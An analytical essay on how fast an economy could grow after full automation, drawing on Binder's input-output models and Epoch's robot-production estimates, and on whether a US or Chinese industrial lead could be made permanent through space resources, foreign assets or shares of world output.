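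In their appendix, they nevertheless conclude that the number of robots would at first take "a few years" to double, a more cautious estimate than the main text's figure of about a year. An economy that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, compared with about tenfold if it doubles every three years.

They expect robots to get cheaper as more are built, so growth would speed up. From cost records in other industries, including chemicals, energy equipment and farming, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times for each doubling of the growth rate. If it took three doublings, and the number of robots at first doubled once a year, the doubling time would fall to six months after three years and to about three weeks within six years. The only figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide the raw data.

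In the last stage, very small machines would build things from the atomic scale up, because small objects are quicker to make. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit flies, whose brains allow fairly complicated behavior, can double their numbers in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks. But rats only have to produce more rats, so they are weak evidence about machines that would have to make everything an economy uses.

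### How fast machines can copy machines

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from much better data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, coming within a couple of percentage points. The US government still compiles the tables, along with records of the machines and buildings each industry owns.

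Binder takes the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaces every worker with robots and computers. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they put all their output back into production.

An invented economy with two industries, one making machines and the other electricity, shows how the calculation works. Making one unit of machines a year requires one unit of installed machines and 0.2 units of electricity a year. Making one unit of electricity a year requires four units of machines. Each extra unit of annual machine output therefore requires 1.8 units of machines, one in the machine industry and 0.8 (0.2 × 4) in power stations. If all new machines go into expansion, output grows at a continuous rate of 1/1.8, or about 56 per cent a year, and doubles in about 15 months. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the rate would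 fall to 46 per cent and doubling would take about 18 months.

With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A gives what each industry buys to make its products, D gives the worn-out capital it has to replace, and B gives the capital it needs for each unit of output. Binder solves for g, the growth rate. Only one mix of industries can sustain the maximum growth rate, and it contains far more machinery, metals and construction than the American economy does today.

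*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from Binder's series on his method, gives a maximum growth rate of about 79 per cent a year for plants running at emergency hours, or a doubling roughly every ten or eleven months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gives 56 per cent at today's operating hours, the same rate as in the invented economy. Construction delays and costlier mining lengthen the doubling time at emergency hours to 1.2 years. Binder's figure of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output follows from halving the growth rate, which turns a ten-month doubling into a 20-month one.

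The result doesn't depend much on the United States, since he gets comparable rates for most of the 18 rich countries he checks. He also writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would not significantly affect the growth rate, but by his own figures it would raise the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years at today's operating hours.

Raw materials would slow growth rather than stop it. Mining is about 1 per cent of output, so even much costlier ores would make little difference. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder expects that, at today's production costs, an economy powered instead by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

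### Why electricity would take four years

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economies lack. Suppose the two-industry economy starts with 100 units of electricity. Households use a fixed 90, and the other 10 go to the machine industry, which makes 50 units of machines a year. All new machines go into making more machines and the electricity they need.

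| Years from the start | Electricity output | Machine output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4.3 | 200 | 550 |
| 6.2 | 400 | 1,550 |
| 7.7 | 800 | 3,550 |

Machine output doubles every 15 months throughout. Electricity takes more than four years to double for the first time because the growing part starts at only a tenth of the total. Once industry uses most of the power, electricity grows almost as fast as machine output.

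Binder's more detailed model, with 71 industries, behaves the same way. At today's operating hours, it gives 4.3, 6.2 and 7.7 years for successive doublings of utility output, though the close match with the invented numbers is luck. Running plants at emergency hours cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, and realistic construction delays bring it back up to about four. Utilities are slow to double because power stations need a lot of capital and the sector is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less slack to redirect to it. Machinery and metals could double within months because the United States now makes so little of them compared with what fast growth would require.

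Binder's results weaken Kokotajlo's argument that a country six months ahead in AI could come to own more than half of the world's useful machinery before its rivals caught up. Binder finds that energy output could not double within two years of full automation, even with full reinvestment. In Binder's two-industry economy, six months of all-out growth raises electricity output by 3 per cent and machine output by about a third. But Binder holds technology fixed, while Kokotajlo imagined a superintelligence that would quickly invent better ways of making things.

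Physics partly determines how much better they could get. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, by Binder, finds that energy is the tightest constraint with current technology, and that a large solar plant takes about 1.6 years to produce enough energy to make up for everything that went into it. Most of a solar panel's mass is there to help it survive outdoors for decades. Panels that lasted one year and used thin materials not yet in large-scale production could generate the energy used to build them in about ten days. After allowing for factories and delays, Binder estimates that such a power system would take at least ten days to a month to double. This estimate is similar to the one Davidson and Hadshar got from flies and rats and is better supported, but it covers only energy. Binder thinks it plausible that production of robots and silicon chips would be harder to speed up because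 of their long supply chains.

### Possible growth and likely growth

The person who cross-posted to the EA Forum *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair description of the tables. They give the maximum growth rate for an economy that has automated everything and in which people choose to reinvest most of what they produce. They don't show whether AI will reach that point or how much people would then choose to reinvest.

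Binder partly agrees. He argues that the usual forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, which he calls a claim about technology, not economics. So the tables can't settle his disagreement with sceptics such as Moll and Imas, who expect AI's economic effects to take much longer. But they are evidence against expecting ordinary growth under full automation.

If one task in 20 still needed people, Binder says, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people would leave the other 19 tasks to do that one. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output rises only about 3.6-fold if AI can never do 5 per cent of tasks. Binder's figure is a better guide if the remaining task is one most people could learn, such as simple assembly, but it would be far too high if the task were repairing the machines that make advanced chips.

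Computing power is a larger uncertainty. Binder assumes that an AI server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers. This assumption rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, for which the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If the work needed a hundred times as much computing, the economy would need about five dollars' worth of data centre for every dollar of yearly wages it replaced, and growth would be much slower. Binder expects such costs to fall quickly. When readers of his series asked whether production of the most advanced chips could expand fast enough, he replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but acknowledged that his broad industry categories might hide a bottleneck there.

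Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Others answered that countries could buy weapons in an arms race, which has no natural limit. Binder makes a similar point about reinvestment. If two equal countries could both grow at 80 per cent a year and one saved everything while the other saved half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. Fast growth is therefore more likely between rivals than in a world without such rivalry, so a contest for dominance might create the conditions that Binder's calculation assumes.

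### What robot makers can do now

Robot production is currently modest. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many robots of each kind the world makes and how fast output is growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
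| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

On average, robot output doubles about every three years. The figure for humanoid robots is the least reliable guide, because most buyers want them for research or marketing, and doubling from a few hundred is easy. Robotic arms already do useful work in factories, and their output has been doubling more slowly than that of any other kind of robot.

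Denain and Rivière used past emergencies to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up production growth. American fighter-plane output was growing 1.25-fold a year before the wartime surge and 2.8-fold a year after it began. In the most comparable cases, such shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock would make output of arms, wheeled robots and drones double every 10 to 16 months. Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time of about a year is therefore roughly what a wartime effort might achieve with human workers and managers.

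The tightest constraint on making humanoid robots is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if they were used for nothing else. That is about 30 times as many humanoids as companies made in 2025. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think makers could increase output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

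In Epoch's projection, Denain and Rivière judge that a surge starting at the end of 2027 could clearly reach a yearly output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots in use about four years after full automation. He considers the two projections broadly comparable, which is reasonable given how uncertain both are, though his is near the optimistic end of Epoch's. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help to build robots, so their figures are a poor guide to later years.

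### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. People usually have China in mind.

China is already strong in much of what an industrial explosion would need. Its firms are competitive or dominant in electric vehicles, clean energy, commercial drones and consumer electronics, according to Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025). China's hold on magnets and batteries would also let it disrupt other countries' robot makers, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. China's Unitree has about 40 per cent of the world market for four-legged robots, and Chinese makers sell basic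 ones for about $1,600. China also uses about a third of the world's electricity, according to *Dan Wang's 2025 annual letter* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of the technology analyst's letter.

The United States has a small lead over China in AI. Noahpinion's *China is winning the other tech race* puts the gap at ten months and notes that Chinese models have recently fallen further behind. The question is whether a ten-month lead in AI is worth more than China's larger industrial base.

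The two-industry economy gives a rough answer. Suppose a second country also makes 100 units of electricity but has twice the machine industry, so it makes 100 units of machines a year and its households use 80 units of power. Its electricity output doubles in 3.2 years instead of 4.3. To catch up in machinery, the country with the smaller machine industry would need a head start of 15 months, the time its machine output takes to double. A 10-month head start would make its machine industry only about 1.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been.

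China also builds faster. Denain and Rivière report that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build there, and two years or more in most Western countries. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay before the materials become useful is about half the construction time. Binder's model gives the following times for American utility output to double and quadruple under different delays.

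| Share of output invested | Factories take one year: doubles, quadruples | Factories take two years: doubles, quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 4.3 years, 6.6 years | 5.8 years, 8.4 years |
| Up to 30% | 5.3 years, 8.5 years | 6.7 years, over 10 years |

Slower building delays the first doubling by about a year and a half, which is longer than the ten-month lead in AI. The comparison somewhat overstates the Western disadvantage, because the model applies the same delay to equipment as to buildings, and American firms can convert existing car plants in six to ten months. AI and robots might also speed up construction most where it is now slowest. Binder found no reliable Chinese data for his model, but he expects China's maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher than America's because Chinese industry uses more labour.

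So China could plausibly win the industrial race even if it loses the race to AGI, provided that it gets good enough AI within about a year of the leader and growth stays near Binder's pace. If doubling times fell to five months, a ten-month lead would let the leader's industry grow fourfold, which would outweigh a rival industry twice as large. Stronger AI might also bring about such fast growth sooner.

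A shortage of chips could also hurt China's chances, because an AI system that runs a factory needs computers. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, accepts that China has a big advantage in energy, but argues that a country needs the power only if it has the chips to use it. If the United States continues to enforce its sanctions poorly, the paper expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement could delay this to the late 2030s. The paper agrees that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion didn't happen until the 2030s.

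Binder's slow first doubling strengthens China's position. Even if AGI arrived in 2028, the United States would still be doubling its electricity for the first time in the early 2030s, when China might have its own chips. An author who doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage makes a similar argument in remarks published by the Lowy Institute. He urges the United States to build more power and revive its manufacturing, because China might do better once computing is no longer the main bottleneck. So far, Washington has spent heavily on chips, batteries and clean energy but largely overlooked robots, according to CSIS's *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*.

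Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* suggests that American robots may be smarter and safer, while Chinese ones are stronger and more durable because China makes better actuators and batteries. Better software can make up for some hardware weaknesses, as when the American company Physical Intelligence got precise work out of simple grippers, but it can't make up for having too few robots.

### Whether authoritarian states have an edge

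China's industrial strength doesn't by itself show that authoritarian government helps. One argument that it does help is that a government that doesn't fear voters or courts can approve a power station quickly and ignore the workers whom robots replace. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers feedback loops that run through software alone, through chip technology as well, or through the whole industrial base. It argues that the last kind is more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which combine strong industry with permissive regulation.

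Such a government can also make its people consume less so that more output goes to investment. In Binder's model, raising the share of output invested from 30 to 50 per cent brings the first doubling of electricity forward by about a year. Investing more than about 70 per cent doesn't speed this up further, because machine makers can't expand any faster. Democracies would be at little disadvantage if their citizens accepted a few years of slow growth in consumption, which would leave them no poorer than before.

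RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that overcapacity, duplication and corruption are endemic in the Chinese system and that many firms make little profit. It adds that the state tolerates low returns because it values scale, learning and independence from the United States, and that Chinese firms often scale up what Western firms invent. This approach would help China in an industrial explosion, because factories that look like overcapacity today would be useful if robots could staff them.

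A reader's comment on Davidson and MacAskill's episode raises an old objection to central planning. AI might calculate how to make a chair with the least wood and labour, but a planner also has to know what people want and what they would accept in return, and prices reveal this. The problem would matter more once the economy turned to making things for people. While most output is machinery for making more machinery, a planner can simply aim for the fastest growth.

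Wartime production gives little support to the idea that authoritarian states expand industry faster. In Denain and Rivière's figures, annual growth in tank output rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold in the Soviet Union and from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold in the United States. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two systems, because the Soviet Union had lost much of its industrial territory to the German invasion. But it does show that a democracy can redirect its factories very quickly when its government treats production as urgent. An authoritarian state's advantage may mostly be that it can start before an emergency convinces people of the need.

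## How a temporary lead could be made permanent

A country that outgrew the world through better technology would probably reach the limits of technology one day. Davidson argues in his Forethought piece that a leader with 90 per cent of world output would then stop growing, and the others would catch up. Once everyone had equally good machines, a country's output would depend on how much land, sunlight and minerals it controlled.

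Suppose the leader produces 90 per cent of world output, and the other countries together have natural resources as good as its own. If the gap between the logarithms of the leader's output and theirs halved every five years, the leader's share would fall to 75 per cent after five years and 63 per cent after ten. If the gap halved every 30 years, roughly the rate at which China has been gaining on the United States in income per head, the leader's share would take 60 years to fall to 63 per cent. To keep its position without holding its rivals back by force, the leader would have to acquire most of the natural resources while it was still ahead.

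### Claiming the sun's energy

Davidson suggests that the leader could take resources nobody owns yet. He mentions the high seas and patents, though patents usually expire after 20 years, but he focuses mainly on solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so capturing the rest could raise output about a billionfold if raw materials didn't run short first. A country that took nearly all of this energy would control more than 99.9 per cent of the resources in the solar system, and could plausibly then claim those beyond it.

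The effect of the new resources depends on how countries divide them. If each claimed a share in proportion to its output, a leader with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the sun's energy. Its relative position wouldn't improve, but the division would preserve whatever lead it had at the time. In the 60–40 race under Davidson's equation, a leader that claimed its share after two doublings of its output would keep 75 per cent, and after four doublings 90 per cent. The others couldn't catch up even if they later copied all its technology, because the resources they held on Earth would be a negligible part of the total.

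Alternatively, the race might be winner-takes-all, so that a leader with 60 per cent of output could take more than 90 per cent of the energy. Space would then create dominance as well as preserve it. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle it. He notes that rivals who expected to be dominated would have a strong reason to stop the leader from taking everything.

### What would make the race winner-takes-all

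The fullest case for a winner-takes-all race is an EA Forum essay, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. It considers a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. Machines would mine asteroids for material to build collectors, which would power more mining. The essay estimates that construction could start between 2035 and 2060 and take between 20 and 60 years. These dates rest partly on an unpublished model, and the essay presents them as a subjective opinion.

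The essay starts from a 2013 design by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong for taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Miners would extract 99 per cent of the material in the last four years of a 31-year programme, which implies that the amount mined doubles about every seven months towards the end. A small head start would therefore become a large lead by the time the swarm was finished.

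The doubling time determines the size of that lead. Suppose two countries start with equal equipment, one a year before the other, and both grow at the same rate until nothing is left to claim.

| Doubling time of industry in space | Share held by the country that started a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 59% |
| 1 year | 67% |
| 7 months | 77% |
| 3 months | 94% |
| 1 month | over 99.9% |

A year's head start would thus produce a winner-takes-all result only if machines in space could double within about three months. One reader of the essay thought they could double in a month, which would let a million-tonne colony process all of Mercury in about four years if it could get rid of the heat. Other readers pointed to obstacles such as radiation, the difficulty of sending power between planets, and possible shortages of rare materials for computers and thrusters.

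Rivals would also have to allow the head start. The same reader argued that countries with the necessary technology wouldn't wait a year, any more than the United States would choose to stop growing its economy for a century. The essay suggests that a country might disguise its project as ordinary asteroid mining, but gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and even then not for long. Another reader compared the gap between today's space industry and the one required to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing it would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

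A follower could also try to catch up by spending more than the leader did. In the essay's example, the leader's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years, so a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. The essay presents this as extremely costly, but several governments could afford it. If the leader had started with $50 billion, however, the rival would need about $4 trillion and enough rockets to launch what it bought.

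A leader might also interfere with its rivals. Collectors closer to the sun would shade those further out, which could start a race to the closest orbit the materials could survive. The country with the best design would win that race, but the losers would probably treat shading as an attack. The essay also suggests lasers and missiles, which plainly are attacks. A leader that relied on them would no longer be winning by economic means alone.

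Blocking rivals' launches with debris looks harder still. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that debris would now destroy about one in two million spacecraft passing through low Earth orbit on their way to deeper space. Even if accidental collisions made the region 500,000 times more dangerous, roughly 78 per cent of launches would get through, and each successful launch would cost about 28 per cent more.

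A greater concern in the note is that a country could establish a self-sustaining base beyond Earth and then deliberately release fine debris to block launches. By the note's formula, about 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized particles, less than twice the payload the world put into orbit in 2025, would cause an average of one collision per launch. But the formula assumes that every collision is fatal, and, according to the note, shielding would probably make such a blockade very difficult. The country would also have to keep replacing particles as they fell out of orbit.

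Davidson doubts that the race in space would matter much, because he thinks growth on Earth might settle the contest first. That depends on how strong increasing returns are. Under Davidson's equation, the leader in the 60–40 race would hold almost everything by the time it reached the limits of growth on Earth. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's weaker estimate, its rivals would still hold a substantial share at that point, so the division of space would matter much more.

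The essay points out that a country trailing on Earth might overtake the leader by investing heavily in space while its rivals spend their resources competing at home. It gives rough odds of 70 per cent that competition on Earth will determine the long-term future and 30 per cent that competition for the sun's energy will.

### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 seems at first to rule out any such claim. Article II bars states from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Article I guarantees every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

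National laws treat material differently once someone has extracted it. A 2015 US statute, available from GovInfo, entitles citizens who commercially recover asteroid or other space resources to own, use and sell them. The Space Review reports that people still disagree about which resources the statute lets citizens own. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws, which Russia has criticised. A company can therefore own the metal it takes from an asteroid even though no country owns the asteroid. If the company mined the whole asteroid, the distinction would have little practical effect.

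The law on sunlight is less clear. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, building a Dyson swarm is currently legal, and nobody objected when the Parker Solar Probe collected energy while orbiting the sun. But the probe is a weak precedent for a swarm that would intercept most of the sun's light. A country that filled the best orbits with collectors would arguably be appropriating them by use, and shading other countries' collectors would be hard to reconcile with free access.

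The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched with seven other countries in 2020, are principles for exploring the Moon, Mars and beyond. By October 2026, 78 countries had signed them. According to NASA's summary, signatories commit, among other things, not to interfere with others' activities. This commitment may favour whoever arrives first, because a country already mining an asteroid could accuse any latecomer of interfering.

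A working group of the UN's space-law subcommittee is negotiating more specific rules. According to the United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026), the group agreed to prepare a consolidated draft of principles for space resources by September 2026 and hopes for consensus by 2027. But the principles would only be recommendations and wouldn't bind anyone.

A dominant economy might not have to break any of these rules. They don't limit how much one country's companies may extract, so a country with most of the world's industry could take most of the accessible material and call it commercial recovery. If it did break the treaty, only weaker states could object. The treaty would be easier to enforce earlier, while the leader still needed other countries' trade and support. Countries would need to have a limit on each country's share in place by that time, and they haven't agreed on one.

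### Who can reach orbit

Launch capacity is already much more concentrated than output. By mid-2026, only 12 countries had shown they could put objects into orbit, according to the OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026). The table combines the OECD's figures for 2025 with payload masses from Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, which cover only part of 2026.

| Measure | United States | China |
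|---|---|---|
| Launches, 2025 | 55% | 28% |
| Objects launched, 2025 | 87% | 8.4% |
| Payload mass, part of 2026 | 85% | 10% |

The United States produces about a quarter of world output and launches more than four fifths of the world's payload mass. If launch capacity decided who claimed space, the American share would be far larger than its share of output. SpaceX accounts for most of the American total, and had carried about 80 per cent of the world's payload mass in 2026 by mid-October, according to *«Аномалия в матрице»* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Many of its payloads are its own Starlink broadband satellites, so the figures partly reflect one firm's business plan.

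The gap in mass may grow, because SpaceX's much larger rocket, Starship, first reached orbit in September 2026 (*Россия заняла третье место по числу космических запусков в сентябре*, 2026). But China is close behind in the number of launches, with 11 in November to America's 12 (*Россия провела три космических запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11*, 2026). In 2026 China also recovered the first stage of an orbital rocket, which only American companies had done before.

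Countries' current shares of space launches would do little to restrain an economy that had outgrown the rest of the world, because it could build as many rockets as it needed. They would matter more in a close race, though self-copying machines would reduce their importance even then. The United States launches about eight times as much mass as China, a lead of three doublings. If industry in space doubled every seven months, China could make up for that lead by starting about 22 months earlier.

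Countries that can't launch their own spacecraft are in a weaker position. They have a legal right of access to space, but no company or government has to sell them a launch.

### Buying land, mines and shares

A leader could also try to make its position permanent on Earth by buying foreign assets while it was rich. This wouldn't raise its share of world output, because GDP counts production where it takes place. A German factory with American owners adds to German GDP. But its profits go to the owners, who keep receiving them even after German engineers have caught up with American ones.

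Automation would make such ownership far more valuable. Suppose the leader's share of world output rises to 60 per cent, then falls back to 25 per cent as other countries catch up. In the meantime, its citizens have bought half of the capital and land in the rest of the world. If owners earned a third of all income, the textbook assumption for capital, the leader would receive 37.5 per cent of world income. If machines did all the work and owners earned everything, it would receive 62.5 per cent, slightly more than at the height of its lead.

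Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If three quarters of it is outside the United States, buying half of that foreign capital would cost $150 trillion, not counting land. American output is about $30 trillion a year. Spending a fifth of it on foreign capital would take 25 years to reach that total, if output and foreign capital grew at the same rate. If American output doubled every year while foreign capital stayed the same, spending the same share would take a little over four years.

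But prices would rise, because owners who expected a boom would ask more for the mines and land that the new industry needed. At first, a leader whose number of machines doubled every year would also earn more by building at home than by buying a foreign mine. Buying abroad would make sense only as growth at home slowed, and by then its rivals might already be catching up.

To acquire more foreign assets than foreigners acquire of its own, a country also has to sell more to the world than it buys. The United States has long done the opposite, and foreigners now own considerably more there than Americans own abroad. Selling AI services could reverse this, but those sales would help spread the technology. American firms could instead buy foreign assets with their own highly valued shares, but the sellers would then own part of the American economy and share in its growth.

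Whether the lead lasted would also depend on what the leader bought. Owning machines would not secure a permanent share of the world's wealth if everyone could make more of them. If the world's stock of machines doubled every year, all of today's machines would make up about 3 per cent of it after five years. Shares in a foreign company would hold their value better, as long as the company kept expanding. Land and mineral deposits, like the sun's energy, are fixed in supply, so their owners could charge for their use indefinitely.

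Unlike an asteroid, however, a foreign mine is under another government's control. Many countries, including the United States, already review foreign purchases on security grounds and can block them. Each government can do this alone, so a follower wouldn't need the broad coalition that a trade embargo would require. But governments short of money might still allow the sales, and others might not notice many small purchases until they had added up.

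After the sale, a host government could also tax foreign owners' profits. A 60 per cent tax would cut the leader's share of world income in the example from 62.5 per cent to 40 per cent. The host could also seize the assets outright, and the owners would then depend on their own government to enforce their property rights. Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951. Two years later Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister responsible, and the British company returned with a 40 per cent share in a new consortium.

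A leader with advanced AI might have a gentler way to enforce its ownership of factories abroad, because it could switch off the software that ran a seized factory. That threat would work only while the host country had no good substitute for the software. Once the leader lost its technological lead, the owners would have to rely on the host's courts, the host's wish to attract more investment, or armed force.

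## What share of world output would be enough

Proposals for how large a lead has to be range from keeping every rival below four fifths of the leader's strength to producing more than 99 per cent of world output. The thresholds are hard to compare because some measure a country against its largest rival and others against the rest of the world, and RAND's are gaps in income per head, not in total output.

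### From near-parity to 99 per cent

The oldest threshold comes from power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958 and later developed with Jacek Kugler. It holds that tension and the risk of war rise when a dissatisfied country catches up with the dominant one. Organski and Kugler measured power by national output and treated two countries as roughly equal once the weaker had 80 per cent of the stronger one's output. A leader that kept every rival below that level could expect few direct challenges, but that alone wouldn't let it dictate terms to other countries. For example, if the leader had 25 per cent of world output and its largest rival had 15 per cent, the rival would be well below the 80 per cent level, but the rest of the world would still produce three quarters of the total.

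A country with more than half of world output would also meet Forethought's 50 per cent condition for outgrowing everyone else, provided that growth accelerates with size. Without that acceleration, a majority is a much smaller advantage. The leader could match everyone else's combined spending on arms or research by devoting the same share of its output, but the others could still devote a larger share. If a leader with 55 per cent of world output spent 5 per cent of its own output on its armed forces, the rest of the world together could outspend it by devoting just over 6 per cent of theirs.

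The table shows how quickly extra effort stops making up for a smaller economy as the gap widens. The last column assumes that the two sides start equal and that the rival doesn't grow.

| Leader's output ÷ rival's | Leader's share of their combined output | What the rival must spend to match a leader spending 5% of its output | Extra growth needed to get there in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (rival at 80%) | 56% | 6% of its output | 1 point a year |
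| 5 | 83% | 25% | 8 points |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 12 points |
| 100 | 99% | 500% | 26 points |

Sytsma uses a five-fold gap to mark where the two sides become clearly unequal, though the follower can still act. The follower would then need a wartime effort to match what the leader does in peacetime. The United States spent roughly two fifths of its output on the Second World War at the peak, and no country has kept up such an effort for decades. So the follower could make up for a five-fold gap by devoting more of its output to the effort, but only for a few years at a time.

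If the leader produced 100 times as much as the follower, 1 per cent of its output would equal everything the follower produced. Sytsma chose 100 because a leader putting a tenth of its output into hardware would then spend ten times the follower's annual output each year. But a tenth is the top of his range, and at the bottom, 0.3 per cent, the leader's hardware spending would equal 30 per cent of the follower's output, which the follower could match in an emergency.

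The reasoning doesn't lead specifically to a 100-fold gap either. If the leader spends a share μ of its output on hardware, that spending matches the follower's whole output when the leader's output is 1/μ times as large. The gap needed is 10-fold if μ is 10 per cent and about 330-fold if μ is 0.3 per cent. So on Sytsma's own argument, a much smaller gap would be enough if the leader mobilised as if for war.

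The growth figures come from the twentieth root of the gap, which is about 1.26 for a 100-fold gap and 1.08 for a five-fold one. If the rival grew 2.5 per cent a year instead of standing still, the leader would need to grow 29 per cent a year for a 100-fold gap and 11 per cent for a five-fold one. Even the lower rate is above 7 per cent, the top of the economists' range in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

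The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world did not grow, the United States would have to grow by about 6 per cent a year for 20 years to produce more than half of world output, about 14 per cent a year to produce five times as much as everyone else combined, and about 33 per cent a year to produce 99 per cent of world output.

RAND's gaps translate directly into shares of output only when the two populations are the same size. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, and its output per head at market prices is already nearly eight times the average for the rest of the world. If that lead grew to 100 times, the United States would produce about 81 per cent of world output, well short of Davidson's 99 per cent.

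A leader that reached Forethought's end point of 99 per cent could lose nine tenths of its economy and still produce about ten times as much as everyone else together. But this margin would shrink quickly once growth stopped and the others began to catch up. If the gap between the logarithms of the leader's output and everyone else's halved every five years, the leader's share would fall from 99 to about 91 per cent in the first five years. Reaching 99 per cent rather than 90 would therefore give the leader only about five extra years.

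### The United States after 1945

At the end of the Second World War, the United States came closer to economic dominance than any other country in modern times. Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), puts its share of world manufacturing at more than half, of all goods at about a third and of gold reserves at almost two thirds. The United States was also the only country with atomic weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

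These advantages did not let the United States run the world. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It kept its hold on eastern Europe, and in 1947 it stopped Poland and Czechoslovakia from accepting American money under the Marshall Plan. Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949 against a government that the United States had supplied. The United States entered the Korean War in 1950 and fought to a stalemate.

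One explanation is that the United States turned little of its wealth into military force. Its armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, when it had at most a few dozen atomic bombs. American leaders also had no wish to conquer the Soviet Union, so the case doesn't show what a country with the same share of output and more ruthless aims might have done.

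Another explanation is that the American lead was smaller than it looked. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that, after adjusting for differences in prices, the United States produced 27 per cent of world output in 1950 and the Soviet Union nearly 10 per cent, a ratio of about 2.8. Paul Bairoch put their shares of world manufacturing in 1953 at about 45 and 11 per cent, a ratio of just over four. On neither measure did the United States have a five-fold lead. The Soviet Union could stay in the contest by spending a much larger share of its output on arms, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

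So the case is good evidence that a lead of three or four to one isn't enough when the leader holds back and the rival doesn't. It doesn't show whether a lead of 100 to one would be enough, and no large country has ever had that kind of lead over another.

The American case also shows how fast a leader's share can shrink without anyone defeating it. By Bairoch's figures, the American share of world manufacturing had fallen to about 32 per cent by 1980, as western Europe and Japan recovered. The United States had paid for part of that recovery because it wanted prosperous allies more than a large share.

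### Market prices, purchasing power and net resources

Whether a country has passed any of these thresholds depends on how one measures its economy. An essay from CIRSD, a Belgrade policy institute, arguing that China is already ahead gives 2025 output at market exchange rates as about $30 trillion for the United States and about $20 trillion for China. But many things cost less in China, so a dollar buys more there. After adjustment for these lower prices, known as purchasing power parity, China had 20 per cent of world output and the United States 15 per cent.

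Under power transition theory, China is well below parity with the United States if output is measured at market prices (67 per cent of the American level) and well past it if output is adjusted for purchasing power (133 per cent). Market prices are the better guide to what a country can buy from others, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or foreign mines, while purchasing power is the better guide to what it can make or hire at home, including soldiers and shells.

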